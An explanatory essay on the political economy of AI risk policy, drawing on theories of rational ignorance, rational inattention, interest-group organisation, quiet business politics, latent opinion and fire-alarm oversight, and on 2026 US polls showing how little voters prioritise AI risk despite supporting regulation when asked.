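# Can AI risk policy last when most voters pay it little attention?

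## Why would a reasonable voter ignore a serious risk?

AI risk policy covers the laws, regulations and official practices meant to keep advanced artificial intelligence from doing serious harm through misuse, accidents or loss of human control. Typical measures require companies to test models before release, report dangerous incidents or let outside inspectors in. For such a rule to work, a legislature has to pass it, an agency has to enforce it, and later governments have to keep and fund it. All of that may have to happen while most voters pay it little attention, which is different from whether they would approve of the rule if a pollster described it to them.

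Voters know little about politics in general. In *Political Ignorance is Both Rational and Radical*, the philosopher Adam Gibbons points out that many cannot name their representatives or say what candidates propose. He quotes the political scientists Richard Lau and David Redlawsk, who called this ignorance "one of the best-documented facts in all of the social sciences". The question is why people who manage the rest of their lives competently remain ignorant about politics, and why they might remain so even when the subject is a danger to them.

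### What one vote is worth

The standard explanation comes from the economist Anthony Downs. His *An Economic Theory of Political Action in a Democracy* (1957) treats political information like any other purchase, which a person should acquire only while the benefit of more exceeds what they give up to get it. They mostly give up time, since even free information takes time to absorb. The benefit is the gain from voting for the party that would actually serve them better. But they get that gain only if their single vote decides the election, because otherwise the same party wins however they vote.

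As a formula:

net value of learning = p × B − c

A voter's expected benefit from becoming informed is the value to them of the better outcome, multiplied by the chance that one vote decides the result. When that benefit isn't worth the time and effort of learning enough to recognise the better outcome, staying uninformed is sensible. Anthony Downs called this rational ignorance.

In *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?*, Gelman, Silver and Edlin (2009) estimated p, the chance that one vote decides the election, using state polls from a week before the 2008 US presidential election. They multiplied the chance that a voter's state would be needed for an electoral college win by the chance that the state would be tied if it was needed. The average American had a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the election. In the four states where a vote counted most, the chance was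 about 1 in 10 million.

Suppose that better AI policy is worth $100,000 to a voter who cares only about their own welfare, and that the election will settle which policy the country gets. If the chance of casting the deciding vote is 1 in 60 million, being informed is worth about 0.17 cents, or a third of a second of reading for a voter who values an hour at $20. Even if the stake is $10 million, to represent the voter's own life, being informed is worth only 17 cents. The stake would have to be $12 billion to justify ten hours of study. A more serious risk raises the stake, but the chance of deciding the election is so small that such a voter still has little reason to study it.

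Even these figures overstate the benefit of studying AI. They assume that the parties differ on it, but Downs observed that voters have almost no incentive to learn when parties resemble each other. They also assume that study is certain to turn a wrong vote into a right one, which is unlikely after a few evenings on a technical subject.

Downs allowed for four kinds of people who would rationally become informed anyway: those who enjoy it, those who expect a very close election, those who want to sway other voters, and those who want to influence policy directly as lobbyists. Everyone else faces a collective problem. If most people were informed, governments would have to serve them better, but each person would benefit whether or not they were informed themselves, so each leaves the effort to others. In the book that followed the article, Downs described the individual's vote as "lost in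 a sea of other votes" (quoted on the blog Cafe Hayek, 2017). Governments avoid a similar problem with defence by forcing everyone to pay taxes. Downs thought they could not force everyone to be well informed, because nobody can easily measure how informed people are or agree on how much each citizen should know. Democracies have generally gone no further than compulsory civics lessons.

### The voter who cares about other people

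Voting has a much higher expected value if the voter cares about other people, as Aaron Edlin, Andrew Gelman and Noah Kaplan argue in "Voting as a rational choice". A policy that brings $100 to each of 300 million people is worth $30 billion. For a voter who values those gains as much as their own and has a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the election, the expected value of voting is $500, which easily justifies a trip to the polling station.

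Gelman (2016) put the chance at about 1 in a million in the best-placed states that year, and at effectively nothing in states such as Wyoming and Oklahoma. The gap between the selfish and the public-spirited voter is enormous at every level:

| Voter | Chance of deciding | Expected value with $100,000 at stake for oneself | Expected value with $100 at stake for each of 300 million people |
|---|---|---|---|
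| Average US voter, 2008 | 1 in 60 million | 0.17 cents | $500 |
| Voter in New Mexico, Virginia, New Hampshire or Colorado, 2008 | 1 in 10 million | 1 cent | $3,000 |
| Voter in the best-placed states, 2016 | 1 in 1 million | 10 cents | $30,000 |

Voting can be rational even in large countries because a bigger electorate lowers the chance that one vote decides the election but raises the number of people who benefit, and the two effects roughly cancel. The philosopher Toby Ord gave a short proof of this, which Gelman (2024) discussed in *A new argument for estimating the probability that your vote will be decisive*. In a simple majority election where the forecast of vote shares has a single peak, the chance of deciding is at least about twice the underdog's chance of winning, divided by the number of voters. With 20 million voters and an underdog who has a one in four chance, that comes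 to 1 in 40 million. The chance can be much smaller in lopsided contests. Gelman gives the example of California in a presidential election, where a tie is far less likely than 1 in 20 million, and he defends voting as rational only when an election is both close and important.

Even when voting is worthwhile, studying the issues first may not be. The $500 is the difference between a vote that is certainly right and one that is certainly wrong. If ten hours of reading raises someone's chance of picking the better side from 50% to 60%, the gain is a tenth of that, or $50, for $200 worth of time. In a state with a 1 in 10 million chance, the same reading would bring $300, more than the time is worth. So Downs's conclusion doesn't hold for some public-spirited voters, mainly those in close contests who learn quickly. Gibbons is persuaded by Jason Brennan and Christopher Freiman's argument that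 the case for rational voting covers only a small, unusually knowledgeable group.

### Attention as a budget

Even a public-spirited voter has to choose what to read about, and AI competes with housing, health care, war and the voter's own job. *Rational Inattention*, a 2006 paper by the economist Christopher Sims, models a person as a communication channel with a fixed capacity, measured in bits. The person divides that capacity among everything they are uncertain about, so attending to one subject means giving up whatever they would have gained by attending to another.

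If people are ignorant because facts are hard to find, making facts easier to find should help. But Sims was interested in free information that people still don't use, such as the data on individual shares that small investors could read in any newspaper. He distinguished this from information that someone has to pay to discover, as when a drug company commissions a clinical trial. More public reports on AI risk would add to the supply of free information, but they wouldn't increase people's capacity to take it in.

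A review of the field by Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt (2021), *Rational Inattention*, gives a formula for how much attention a person pays in a simple case, a manager who sets a price without knowing market conditions exactly:

attention = max(0, 1 − λ / (2ra²σ²))

Attention runs from 0 (none) to 1 (full). λ is how much effort it takes to process information, r is the size of the stakes, a is how strongly the best action depends on the unknown fact, and σ² is how uncertain the person is to begin with. If λ is 2 and both a and σ² are 1, the formula reduces to 1 − 1/r. Attention is then 0.75 when the stakes are 4, 0.5 when they are 2, and zero when they are 1 or less.

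If a voter's only stake in knowing about AI policy is a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding an election, r is tiny, and because of that cut-off the model predicts no attention rather than a little. A new and poorly understood risk does have a large σ², which raises attention, but σ² would have to be millions of times larger to offset so small a stake. Private decisions are different because the person's own choice settles them. Someone deciding whether to retrain because of AI has good reason to learn what it can do at work, but may still have no reason to learn how a government should inspect it.

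The exact formula may not fit voting well. Maćkowiak and colleagues think the theory fits best where people make similar decisions repeatedly and have plenty of information, whereas a vote that touches on an unfamiliar technology comes only every few years. But most models of costly information share the broader result that people attend more when they have more at stake.

### Beliefs that cost nothing

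Downs and Sims explain why people might have no view, or a vague one. The economist Bryan Caplan wanted to explain why people hold confident views that are wrong. According to Gibbons's summary of his theory, which Caplan called rational irrationality, the drawbacks of being rational about politics outweigh the benefits. A shopper who misjudges the quality of a car suffers for the mistake, but a voter who is wrong about trade policy is free to believe whatever is comfortable, because the policy would have been the same either way.

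The argument applies to AI risk with little change. Most people's money and careers don't depend on the technology, and a correct belief about its dangers would protect them no better than a mistaken one. Their beliefs then depend on whether worry makes them look foolish or far-sighted to their friends, and whether it fits the politics they already have. Someone with a few shares in a chip company has a small financial reason to doubt the danger, which is enough when there is no reason against doing so. More surprisingly, the same is true of many employees of AI companies, who have large salaries and little individual effect on the overall risk. Heads of laboratories and senior politicians, however, can change the outcome through their decisions, so a mistaken belief could do them great harm, though some might knowingly take a gamble that favours themselves.

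This account is plausible, but it does not predict which mistake people will make. They might dismiss a real danger because doing so is comforting, or exaggerate a small one because they enjoy drama. The account also cannot establish whether the danger is real, since a belief held for social reasons may still be true.

### Knowledge, opinion, salience and latent opinion

How much voters know about AI risk, how much they care about it and what they would accept are separate questions. They are easy to confuse, and four terms help to keep them apart.

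Knowledge is what a person correctly understands, such as what a law requires of AI developers. Opinion is the side a person takes when asked. Salience is how much the issue matters to them when they think about politics or vote. Latent opinion is a view they do not actively hold now but would form if an event or a political opponent drew their attention to the issue.

A voter might never have read an AI bill, tell a pollster that she strongly favours safety testing, and then choose a candidate entirely on taxes. She has a firm opinion but no knowledge of the issue, and its salience to her is close to zero. If an AI system shut down her local hospital, she might be furious with whoever had voted against testing. That potential anger is part of her latent opinion today, although no survey can measure it directly and she could not reliably predict it herself.

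Downs's calculation most directly explains why voters know little about an issue. It doesn't imply that they lack opinions, because answering a question takes only seconds. Salience can also rise without voters learning more, as it would for this voter after the hospital failure. A politician who expects that reaction has a reason to care about an issue that nobody is raising now.

### Can voters manage without the knowledge?

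Voters may not need to study an issue at all, because they can borrow the judgement of someone who has. Downs thought party ideologies worked this way. A voter who finds that a party's policies match its general outlook can compare outlooks and skip the policies, and a party that strayed too far from its stated outlook would lose voters' trust. Later writers extended the idea to cues from experts, newspapers and interest groups. Gibbons, drawing on Lau and Redlawsk, replies that some cues mislead, and that finding out which ones are reliable takes much of the effort that cues were supposed to save. This seems harder with a new issue. Voters can check a party's decades-long record on taxes against experience, but its position on AI may be only a year or two old and unconnected to anything else the party stands for.

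A more mathematical defence of the uninformed electorate is that voters' mistakes might cancel out. The essay *When Ignorance Isn't Bliss* is mostly about the harm ignorance does, but it leaves open the possibility that voters could act together as if each were informed. Suppose that 20,000 of a million voters know which of two policies is better and the rest vote at random. The random votes split almost evenly, with a typical gap of about 1,000, so the informed voters decide the result nearly every time.

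This argument works only if the errors are independent. If a little over 51% of the 980,000 uninformed voters favour the worse policy, they cancel out the informed group's votes, and with any larger share the worse policy wins. Caplan's theory gives a reason to expect such leans, since people who choose comfortable beliefs often find the same ones comfortable. Shared films, news stories and party loyalties could have the same effect with AI. The size and direction of any such lean would have to be measured.

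### People who do not know what there is to know

In Downs's theory, voters consider whether learning about politics is worthwhile and decide it isn't. Jeffrey Friedman and other critics discussed by Gibbons doubt that most people have ever considered the question. People who do not register to vote mostly do not explain it by saying that one vote makes no difference, and someone who has never thought about the odds that their vote will matter cannot have stayed uninformed because of them. On this view, most political ignorance is "radical", meaning that people are unaware of what they are missing and so have not chosen, rationally or otherwise, to remain ignorant.

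Gibbons thinks each account is right about a different kind of ignorance. A person who hears colleagues discussing a candidate's economic plan and does not look it up has chosen not to learn about it. The same person has probably never heard of the scholarly dispute over John Locke's theory of property, so they never had the chance to make that choice. Voters seem to have both kinds of ignorance about AI risk. Someone may skip an article about whether AI could escape human control, and also not know that laboratories test models for their ability to help make weapons, or that people disagree about how to run those tests.

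The two kinds can also overlap, because people respond to incentives without noticing. Someone may have formed a habit of ignoring political news because it was never of any use to them, even if they have never put it that way. Downs could also defend his model more abstractly, since he held that models should be judged by their predictions and not by the realism of their assumptions. That is a fair answer if the aim is only to predict that voters will be uninformed, but it is less helpful to anyone who wants to change that.

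Gibbons argues that whether a reward can reduce voters' ignorance depends more on the complexity of the information than on the cause of the ignorance. This view rejects the inference that a reward could change ignorance people have chosen. It also rejects the political theorist Paul Gunn's argument that no incentive will end people's ignorance if they do not know what there is to learn. A modest reward might get many people to learn the name of their representative, but it would probably not enable them to judge whether a safety test measures what its designers intended. A good deal of AI risk policy depends on questions of that kind.

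## How does voters' inattention change what politicians do?

Voters' inattention changes what politicians do mainly because it is uneven. If every voter ignored every policy to the same degree, candidates would get a weaker response to good and bad proposals alike, and they would still win the most votes by offering whatever benefited people most overall. In practice, some people follow a policy closely because it could ruin their business, while most of the people it would protect have never heard of it. A politician who wants to stay in office therefore has a reason to treat the two groups differently.

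### How candidates respond to what voters notice

*Electoral Competition with Rationally Inattentive Voters* (Matějka and Tabellini, 2021) models an election between two candidates who care only about winning. Voters first form expectations about what each candidate will propose and decide how much attention to pay to each part of it. The candidates then choose their platforms, but small errors in working out the details make the final versions differ slightly from what voters expected. Voters see those final versions imperfectly, but more clearly where they chose to pay more attention. They vote based on what they saw and how much they like each candidate for other reasons. The winner carries out their platform.

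The formula for how much attention a voter pays has the same shape as the one for the price-setting manager in the research on rational inattention:

attention = max(m, 1 − k / (u²σ²))

As before, attention rises with the stakes (u) and the voter's uncertainty (σ²), and falls with the difficulty of taking in information (k). The difference is the minimum, m, the attention people give without trying, as when they turn on the radio.

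If a candidate improves a policy by $100 for someone whose attention is 0.1, that person's estimate of the platform rises by only $10 on average. So a candidate who wants to win adds up benefits and losses, weighting each by the attention of the people who receive them.

Suppose a safety rule would cost 1 million people $5,000 each and be worth $100 each to 100 million others. The losses would total $5 billion and the gains $10 billion, so the country would be $5 billion better off. But if the losers notice 80% of the losses and the gainers notice only 10% of the gains, the noticed loss is $4 billion and the noticed gain is $1 billion, so both candidates oppose the rule.

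The formula can produce exactly these weights. Let u be the dollars each person has at stake, k/σ² be 5 million and the minimum be 0.1. The losers' attention is then 1 − 5 million/25 million, or 0.8. For the gainers the same sum is far below zero, so they stay at the minimum, and they would stay there until each had about $2,360 at stake. Candidates would change sides before that, once the rule was worth more than $400 to each gainer, but by then its benefits would be eight times its costs. Cheaper information makes matters worse here. If k halves, the losers' attention rises to 0.9 while the gainers remain at the minimum, and the noticed loss grows to $4.5 billion. (The full model deals with small adjustments to a policy, not a yes-or-no choice, so these sums illustrate the direction of the effect and not its likely size.)

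### Small groups, extreme views and public goods

In that example, a few people have a lot at stake because the rule costs them a lot. Matějka and Tabellini show that people can also have a lot at stake because policy is already far from what they want. They assume that each further step away from a voter's preferred policy hurts more than the step before. People with extreme views usually live with policies far from the ones they want, so a small change matters more to them. They therefore watch more closely, and candidates give them more weight. Small groups gain for a similar reason. Candidates set policy closer to what the larger group wants, which gives the smaller group more reason to watch. The smaller group still doesn't outweigh the larger one, but policy ends up closer to what it wants than it would if all voters were fully informed.

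American survey data from 2012 and 2016 are consistent with this. People with extreme views on government spending, globalisation or civil rights reported paying more attention to politics than other people did, by between 5% and 17% of the average level, depending on the issue. For people with extreme views on all three, the difference was about 20%. Allowing for party loyalty barely changed it. These are correlations, though, and following politics might itself make people more extreme. The prediction about small groups is less secure, because commercial media cater to large audiences and so make information easier for them to get, which works against it.

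Paying close attention to AI policy could give either side more influence. A million people whose savings depend on AI companies would gain influence this way, but so would a million people who were badly frightened of the technology.

The model's predictions are more discouraging for policies that benefit everyone. Voters broadly agree on how much of a general public good they want, so they expect both candidates to provide about that much and see little to gain by checking. They disagree about special tax breaks, because each group wants its own and the others oppose it, so each group watches its own break closely. Suppose there are three equal groups, and a tax break worth $30 to one of them costs $36 in public services, spread evenly over all three. If attention is 0.8 to the break and 0.1 to the services, voters notice $24 of the gain and $3.60 of the loss. A candidate therefore benefits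 from offering every group a break. Each group then gains $30 but loses $36 of services, which leaves it worse off than if no group had received a break.

Protection against an AI catastrophe is a public good of this kind, since hardly anyone wants the catastrophe. Making information about a public good easier to get has no effect in the model, because voters don't expect to learn anything that would change their vote. An open fight between the parties over AI would draw more attention. Matějka and Tabellini point to research showing that US senators' speeches become more divisive in election years, as one would expect if voters notice conflict.

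These results depend on some strong assumptions. Voters in the model study politics as if their own vote would decide the election, because they want to cast a meaningful vote, so the model doesn't address Downs's question of why anyone would bother. They also predict, correctly on average, what the candidates will propose. That is hard to accept for a new technology, because many people may suppose that somebody already checks AI models for danger, or may never have thought about it. The model also assumes that candidates keep their promises, and that voters judge proposals before an election instead of punishing politicians afterwards for what went wrong. Leaving out that punishment is a serious omission when people notice a risk only after it has done harm.

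### Who can organise

Voters in this model influence policy without meeting. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that people with a lot at stake have a further advantage when there are only a few of them, because a small group can organise much more easily than a crowd.

Suppose that the $5 billion cost of the safety rule fell on ten companies, at $500 million each. If a $10 million campaign cut the rule's chance of passing by five percentage points, it would be worth $25 million to each company, so a single company could profit by paying for the whole campaign. Someone who stands to gain $100 from the rule and gives $10 to an equally effective campaign for it can expect to get back about a two-thousandth of a cent. They would do better to keep the $10 and hope that other people pay. Olson thought large groups could overcome this problem only through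 coercion or selective incentives, meaning benefits that go only to contributors.

Melnick, in *Strange Bedfellows Make Normal Politics*, tests Olson's theory against American environmental law and finds it "seriously incomplete". The theory seems to imply that laws protecting a diffuse public should hardly exist, or should exist only where some industry profits from them. Yet the Environmental Protection Agency stayed on adversarial terms with the companies it regulated, and its rules grew stricter over time. Environmental groups survived partly on selective incentives such as calendars and recreation guides, but also on foundation grants, legal fees from cases they won, and small donations from people who simply believed in the cause.

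Some companies did profit from environmental rules. In 1977 eastern producers of dirty coal joined environmentalists in supporting a requirement for equipment that cleans power-station smoke. The economist Bruce Yandle called such alliances "Baptists and bootleggers", because Baptists support laws against selling alcohol on Sundays for moral reasons, while bootleggers support them because they shut down competitors. Melnick thinks the groups that profit are usually junior partners and can't keep a policy going for long once the moral campaigners lose interest. AI safety organisations could certainly find wealthy donors, as environmental groups did, but it is less clear that people would feel the kind of affection for their cause that they feel for forests and rivers.

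### Four kinds of politics

The political scientist James Q. Wilson gave a more detailed account in *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), after he and his collaborators studied nine regulatory agencies. He sorted policies by whether their costs and benefits fall on a few people or on many. The examples here come from *Assessing the Lay of the Land*, a teaching chapter on interest groups.

| | A few bear the costs | Many share the costs |
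|---|---|---|
| **A few get the benefits** | Interest-group politics: cable companies against satellite companies | Client politics: subsidies for sugar growers |
| **Many share the benefits** | Entrepreneurial politics: closing tax loopholes | Majoritarian politics: the creation of Social Security |

A rule that makes a handful of AI developers test their models before release falls under entrepreneurial politics, because the developers would bear the cost at once while everyone would get a slightly lower chance of disaster. Policies of this kind are the hardest to pass. *Assessing the Lay of the Land* concludes that they usually can't succeed against organised opponents. The exceptions mostly depend on a political entrepreneur, someone willing to spend years organising the beneficiaries or finding industries that would gain. A shocking event can also help, but opponents then call for more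 study and wait for the public to lose interest.

Other AI policies belong elsewhere in the table. Publicly funded safety research would spread both costs and benefits widely. It resembles the chapter's example of defending the Earth against asteroids, which has no real opponents but also no well-organised group demanding it. A licence that only established companies could afford would be closer to client politics. If a rule made AI developers liable for losses at banks or hospitals, two organised industries would be on opposite sides, and neither would need voters to take an interest.

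The teaching chapter changes Wilson's scheme by sorting policies according to which side has organised, because politics partly determines who pays for a policy. That seems right for AI. A legislature can fund inspections through a fee on developers or out of general taxes, and the choice affects who will actively oppose the bill, so the less fair way to pay may sometimes be easier to pass.

### When officials defer to business

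Organised companies still have to persuade somebody, even when the public isn't paying attention. *Quiet Politics and Business Power*, by the political scientist Pepper Culpepper (2011), examines how they do it by comparing the rules on hostile takeovers in France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands. Managers care a great deal about these rules, which govern attempts to buy a company against its managers' wishes, but most voters never think about them. Although the four countries ended up with different rules, in each one the managers of large companies got the rules they wanted, often against substantial opposition. *Quiet politics* (2011), a review of the book, describes the managers' main advantages as a strong lobby and the deference that legislators and reporters show to their expertise. Managers also sit on the committees that write the rules.

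In the Netherlands, the Liberal Party, which was in government from 1994 to 2006, and institutional investors such as pension funds wanted to make takeovers easier. The managers' lobby beat them every time, according to Culpepper's *The Netherlands and the Myth of the Corporatist Coalition* (2010). In 1997 a committee under a former chief executive drew up 40 voluntary recommendations on how companies should be run, which companies largely ignored. Finance scholars treat the committee as a textbook failure of self-regulation, but Culpepper points out that it left managers' takeover defences in place, which was what they cared about most. Most major Dutch listed companies still have such defences, according to *Corporate M and A 2026* (de Boorder, Garcia Nelen and colleagues, 2026).

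Culpepper traced how decisions came about and interviewed many of the people involved, which is better evidence than a correlation between lobbying and results. The Dutch case also weakens the obvious alternative explanation, that governing parties decide such things, because the Liberals, a governing party, wanted reform for twelve years and didn't get it. But they may not have wanted it enough to spend much effort on it. Four countries and one area of law are also a narrow base for a general theory.

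The theory also covers noisy issues, those that voters follow closely. In *Business Power and Democratic Politics* (2010), Culpepper writes that "business power goes down as political salience goes up". His main contrasting case is executive pay, where the public was angry and managers' expertise counted for much less. But public attention does not always hurt business. In *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* (2021), Culpepper describes how Swiss companies, acting together, persuaded voters to reject an inheritance tax by presenting it as a threat to small firms. In the Netherlands, foreign bids for well-known companies such as Unilever and AkzoNobel set off a long public debate. According to Financier Worldwide's *Dauntless Dutch defending* (2019), the results included a proposal to give company boards more protection. Publicity seems to remove the advantage that insiders get from working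 in private, but voters may still side with them.

Frontier AI looks well suited to quiet politics, since officials will often have to ask the company that built a model how to test it. But Culpepper's later article finds that companies are less united than they used to be. After the financial crisis, Britain's large banks stopped defending their common interests and each tried to protect its own structure, which left the government freer to impose reforms. The article also finds that unions in Denmark, like companies, do well in private negotiation. Independent safety researchers with expertise and a seat on the right committee might too, although they would have less bargaining power than a union that can call a strike.

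### Fear of voters who may wake up

Politicians often seem nervous about voters who are paying no attention. In *The Logic of Congressional Action* (1990), the political scientist R. Douglas Arnold argued that legislators respond to latent opinion. Before a vote, they consider how people would react if someone explained to them what their representative had done. Melnick quotes Arnold's warning that "legislators ignore inattentive publics at their peril".

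Voters' latent opinions become dangerous to politicians when somebody is ready to stir them up. Arnold's example is the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader, who never organised consumers in large numbers. He labelled votes in Congress as for or against the consumer, journalists spread the labels, and challengers used them in elections. After he had roused the public several times, the label alone was usually enough of a threat. Environmental groups copied the method with a list of the worst legislators, the "Dirty Dozen".

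Blame also has to be traceable, meaning that voters can connect a harm to a decision and the decision to a particular politician. Voters can easily trace a disaster to a recorded vote to abolish the safety testing that would have prevented it, but it is much harder to trace one to a small cut in the testing agency's budget, deep inside a spending bill. Legislators know this and can make unpopular choices without attaching anyone's name to them.

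The fear also has to be large enough to outweigh other pressures. Suppose that opposing a safety rule raises a legislator's chance of re-election by one percentage point because it pleases local employers, and that blame after a disaster would lower it by 20 points. Opposing the rule then helps the legislator if the chance of such a disaster before the next election is below 5%. Many of the AI risks that worry experts most are probably below that in any one electoral term, and a legislator close to retirement has even less reason to fear blame. Minor but more frequent incidents may therefore do more to deter politicians from opposing safety rules than the possibility of a catastrophe. Latent opinion can also favour weaker rules if voters would be angrier about losing a useful product than about a danger they had never seen.

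### Outsiders who raise the alarm

A legislature that wants an agency to enforce a rule cannot watch it every day. McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, distinguished two kinds of oversight. In "police patrols", legislators examine an agency's work themselves to look for problems. In "fire alarms", they set up procedures for affected people to complain, and they step in when someone does. As Cameron and Gordon (2021) explain the argument in *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability*, fire alarms take legislators less effort, and the threat of a complaint can keep officials in line even if nobody ever makes one. A Congress that seems to be neglecting an agency may therefore be relying on others to report problems.

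Congress also does some patrolling. MacDonald and McGrath (2016) note that its committees spend considerable resources monitoring agencies. Feinstein's *Congress in the Administrative State* finds that this oversight significantly affects what agencies do, even though Congress is poorly set up to provide it.

Alarms can work on voters too, and Cameron and Gordon use a model to show why bad news affects them so strongly. In the model, skilled officials always choose the right policy, and unskilled ones do so more than half the time. Suppose a voter thinks an official has a 50% chance of being skilled, and unskilled officials are right 60% of the time. Learning that a policy was right raises the voter's estimate to 62.5%, while learning that it was wrong lowers it to zero. Election challengers therefore have a strong incentive to search for mistakes, and incumbents to avoid them.

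But voters have to believe the warning. Cameron and Gordon find that challengers' warnings inform voters only if voters can check them with almost no effort, since otherwise an incumbent can dismiss them as fake. Voters also learn little from campaigners whose position is fixed. An association of civil engineers will always give the country's bridges a failing grade, so the grade reveals little about the bridges. Similarly, an organisation that calls every new AI model dangerous tells voters very little, as does a company that calls all its own models safe. If people raise the alarm too often, even a sympathetic legislature may stop responding.

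Failures are also often harder for outsiders to notice in AI than in ordinary government services. People notice and complain when their pension doesn't arrive, but if a model fails a safety test inside a company, nobody outside may ever find out. Fire-alarm oversight of AI would therefore depend on getting information to outsiders, for instance through compulsory incident reports or protection for employees who speak up. Even then, voters might see the government act without being able to judge whether the action helped. Cameron and Gordon warn that politicians may then choose whatever looks right to voters, even when they know it is useless.

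### What each account predicts

These accounts overlap, and more than one may be right about the same law. But they differ on when a government will adopt a rule against a technical risk that few voters follow, and on what will happen to the rule later.

| Account | When a government adopts the rule | What happens once attention fades | What would count against the account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention-weighted elections | When the people watching closely gain from it, or nobody watching loses much | Candidates trade it away for benefits to attentive groups, even if information about it is cheap | Candidates support it although its losers are attentive and its beneficiaries are not |
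| Organised interests | When someone organises the beneficiaries, or some companies stand to profit | Companies weaken it as the groups supporting it decline | It survives with organised opponents and no organised supporters |
| Quiet politics | When large companies accept its content, whichever party governs | It stays on the companies' terms until the subject becomes noisy | Officials impose a strict rule on a united industry while the public ignores the subject |
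| Latent opinion | When legislators fear that voters could trace a future disaster to them | Legislators avoid open repeal but may cut funding where voters won't notice | Legislators openly repeal it although blame would be easy to trace |
| Fire-alarm oversight | When legislators can leave the monitoring to outsiders | Agencies enforce it where outsiders can detect and prove breaches, and neglect it elsewhere | Agencies neglect it despite credible complaints that reach legislators |

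We would learn little from a rule that failed because a few rich companies opposed it, since the first three accounts all predict that. We would learn more from a strict rule that passed quietly over the objections of a united industry, or from an attempt at repeal, which would show whether legislators fear voters who have said nothing. It is important to establish what companies wanted before each rule passed, because many later claim to have supported it all along. Budgets and inspections matter as well as the text of the law, because a rule can remain law long after anyone has stopped enforcing it.

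## How much attention do voters pay to AI risk?

Few voters bring up AI risk unprompted, but most favour stricter rules when asked. In the autumn of 2026, the share of Americans who appeared concerned about AI was 1%, 35% or 91%, depending on the question. The lowest figure comes from asking people to name the country's problems in their own words. The highest comes from asking whether AI guardrails are important, and few people would say they aren't. The lower figures are probably the better guide to whether AI policy could win or lose a politician votes.

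### What voters mention unprompted

Each month Gallup (2026) asks about 1,000 American adults, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" They answer in their own words and can name more than one problem. Gallup's *Most Important Problem* has no category for AI, and the closest is "advancement of computers/technology". In April, August and September 2026, 1% of respondents gave an answer in that category, and fewer than 0.5% did in March, May, June and July. In September, by comparison, 30% named the government or poor leadership, 13% the cost of living and 10% immigration.

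That 1% may include people complaining about smartphones or social media, so the share who named a danger from AI was probably lower. Some worries about AI may be counted in other categories, since someone who fears losing their job to a chatbot might just say "jobs". But only 1% named jobs or unemployment in September, so there can't be many such people.

A score of 1% is not unusual, though. Climate and the environment, crime, abortion and national security also got 1% each in September, and American politicians do not ignore them. Those issues have had laws, agencies and campaign groups for decades, and some voters will reject a candidate over abortion alone. A low score is a bigger disadvantage for an issue like AI risk, which has few such institutions or voters yet.

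People in other countries also put everyday concerns first. In Gallup's *The World's Most Important Problem* (2026), adults in 107 countries and areas most often named the economy, work, governance and safety as their own country's most pressing problem. That ranking is too coarse to show how often people in Britain or the European Union think about AI, and they may differ from Americans in this.

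### Why the question changes the answer

People might not mention AI in response to an open question because it doesn't occur to them, or because they think other problems are worse. A closed list helps to separate these explanations, because everyone who reads it has seen AI offered as an answer. The polling firm Echelon Insights gives voters such a list and asks them to choose the biggest and second-biggest issues facing the country. In June 2026, 1% put AI first and 3% put it second (Echelon Insights, 2026). In the July results, which Puck (2026) published, the figures were 2% and 2%, while 45% chose the cost of living first or second. The online magazine The Argument polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June and got a similar result, with 6% listing AI as one of their top two issues (*25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, 2026).

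The figure is far higher when people can choose as many issues as they like. AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, surveyed 1,119 adults on 8–12 October. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reports that 35% said AI was among the most important issues in their vote, compared with 85% for the economy, 84% for the cost of living, 69% for health care and 64% for the war with Iran. Those five answers add up to 337%, so the average respondent called more than three issues "most important". About 4 in 10 registered voters in the same poll wanted Congress to make new AI laws a high priority, but the title of the Associated Press' *Voters want the next Congress to focus on costs and Iran* (2026) suggests that other subjects came first.

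Most of the gap between 1% and 35% therefore seems to come from having to choose. Reminding voters that AI is an option barely raises the share who put it first. Letting them pick two issues brings AI's share to about 5%, and removing the limit brings it to 35%. These polls come from different firms and months, so the size of each effect is rough, but the ranking of the effects is probably not due to chance. Publicity alone might not do much to raise AI among voters' priorities, because many people who already think it important think several other issues are more important.

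Support is higher still when the question is about AI alone. Quinnipiac University polled 1,202 adults on 24–27 September, and EconoTimes reports that 91% considered AI guardrails important and 86% supported independent safety standards even if these slowed development. Quinnipiac University's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) reports that 71% preferred candidates who supported stricter guardrails. These questions did not ask respondents to weigh guardrails against other priorities, such as lower taxes or loyalty to a party. Other pollsters also find support for regulation when their wording favours it less. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026), a survey from August, found that 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans wanted strict regulation of AI.

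| What people had to do | Poll | Share for AI | Leading answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the country's top problem in their own words | Gallup, about 1,000 adults, September 2026 | 1% (all computers and technology) | Government or poor leadership, 30% |
| Choose the two biggest issues from a list | Echelon Insights poll of voters in Puck, July 2026 | 4% | Cost of living, 45% |
| Give their own top two issues | The Argument, 3,008 registered voters, 29 May–3 June 2026 | 6% | |
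| Choose every issue that is among the most important in their vote | AP-NORC, 1,119 adults, 8–12 October 2026 | 35% | Economy, 85% |
| Say whether AI guardrails are important | Quinnipiac, 1,202 adults, 24–27 September 2026 | 91% | No other issue offered |

### Expecting a disaster and voting on something else

In The Argument's poll, voters who said AI was likely to drive humanity extinct were only slightly more likely than other voters to rank it among their top issues. Of all voters, 27% said extinction was likely, including 25% who did not rank AI among their top issues. That leaves about 2% who did, or roughly 1 in 14 of those who said extinction was likely, compared with about 1 in 18 of the other voters. Both ratios are approximate because the percentages are rounded.

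Rational ignorance explains why these people might not study AI, but not why they rank it so low in a survey. Lakshya Jain, The Argument's director of political data, and his colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs think the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see AI's effects in their own lives. The answers may also overstate how worried people are. Someone can call extinction likely but think it is centuries away, or pick the gloomy option without having thought about the question before. In a March 2026 YouGov poll, 41% of respondents were concerned that some technology, not necessarily AI, would end the human race, but only 14% were very concerned.

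The poll's title is too strong in one respect, because a voter who is behind on the rent and can choose only two issues may leave out AI and still care about it.

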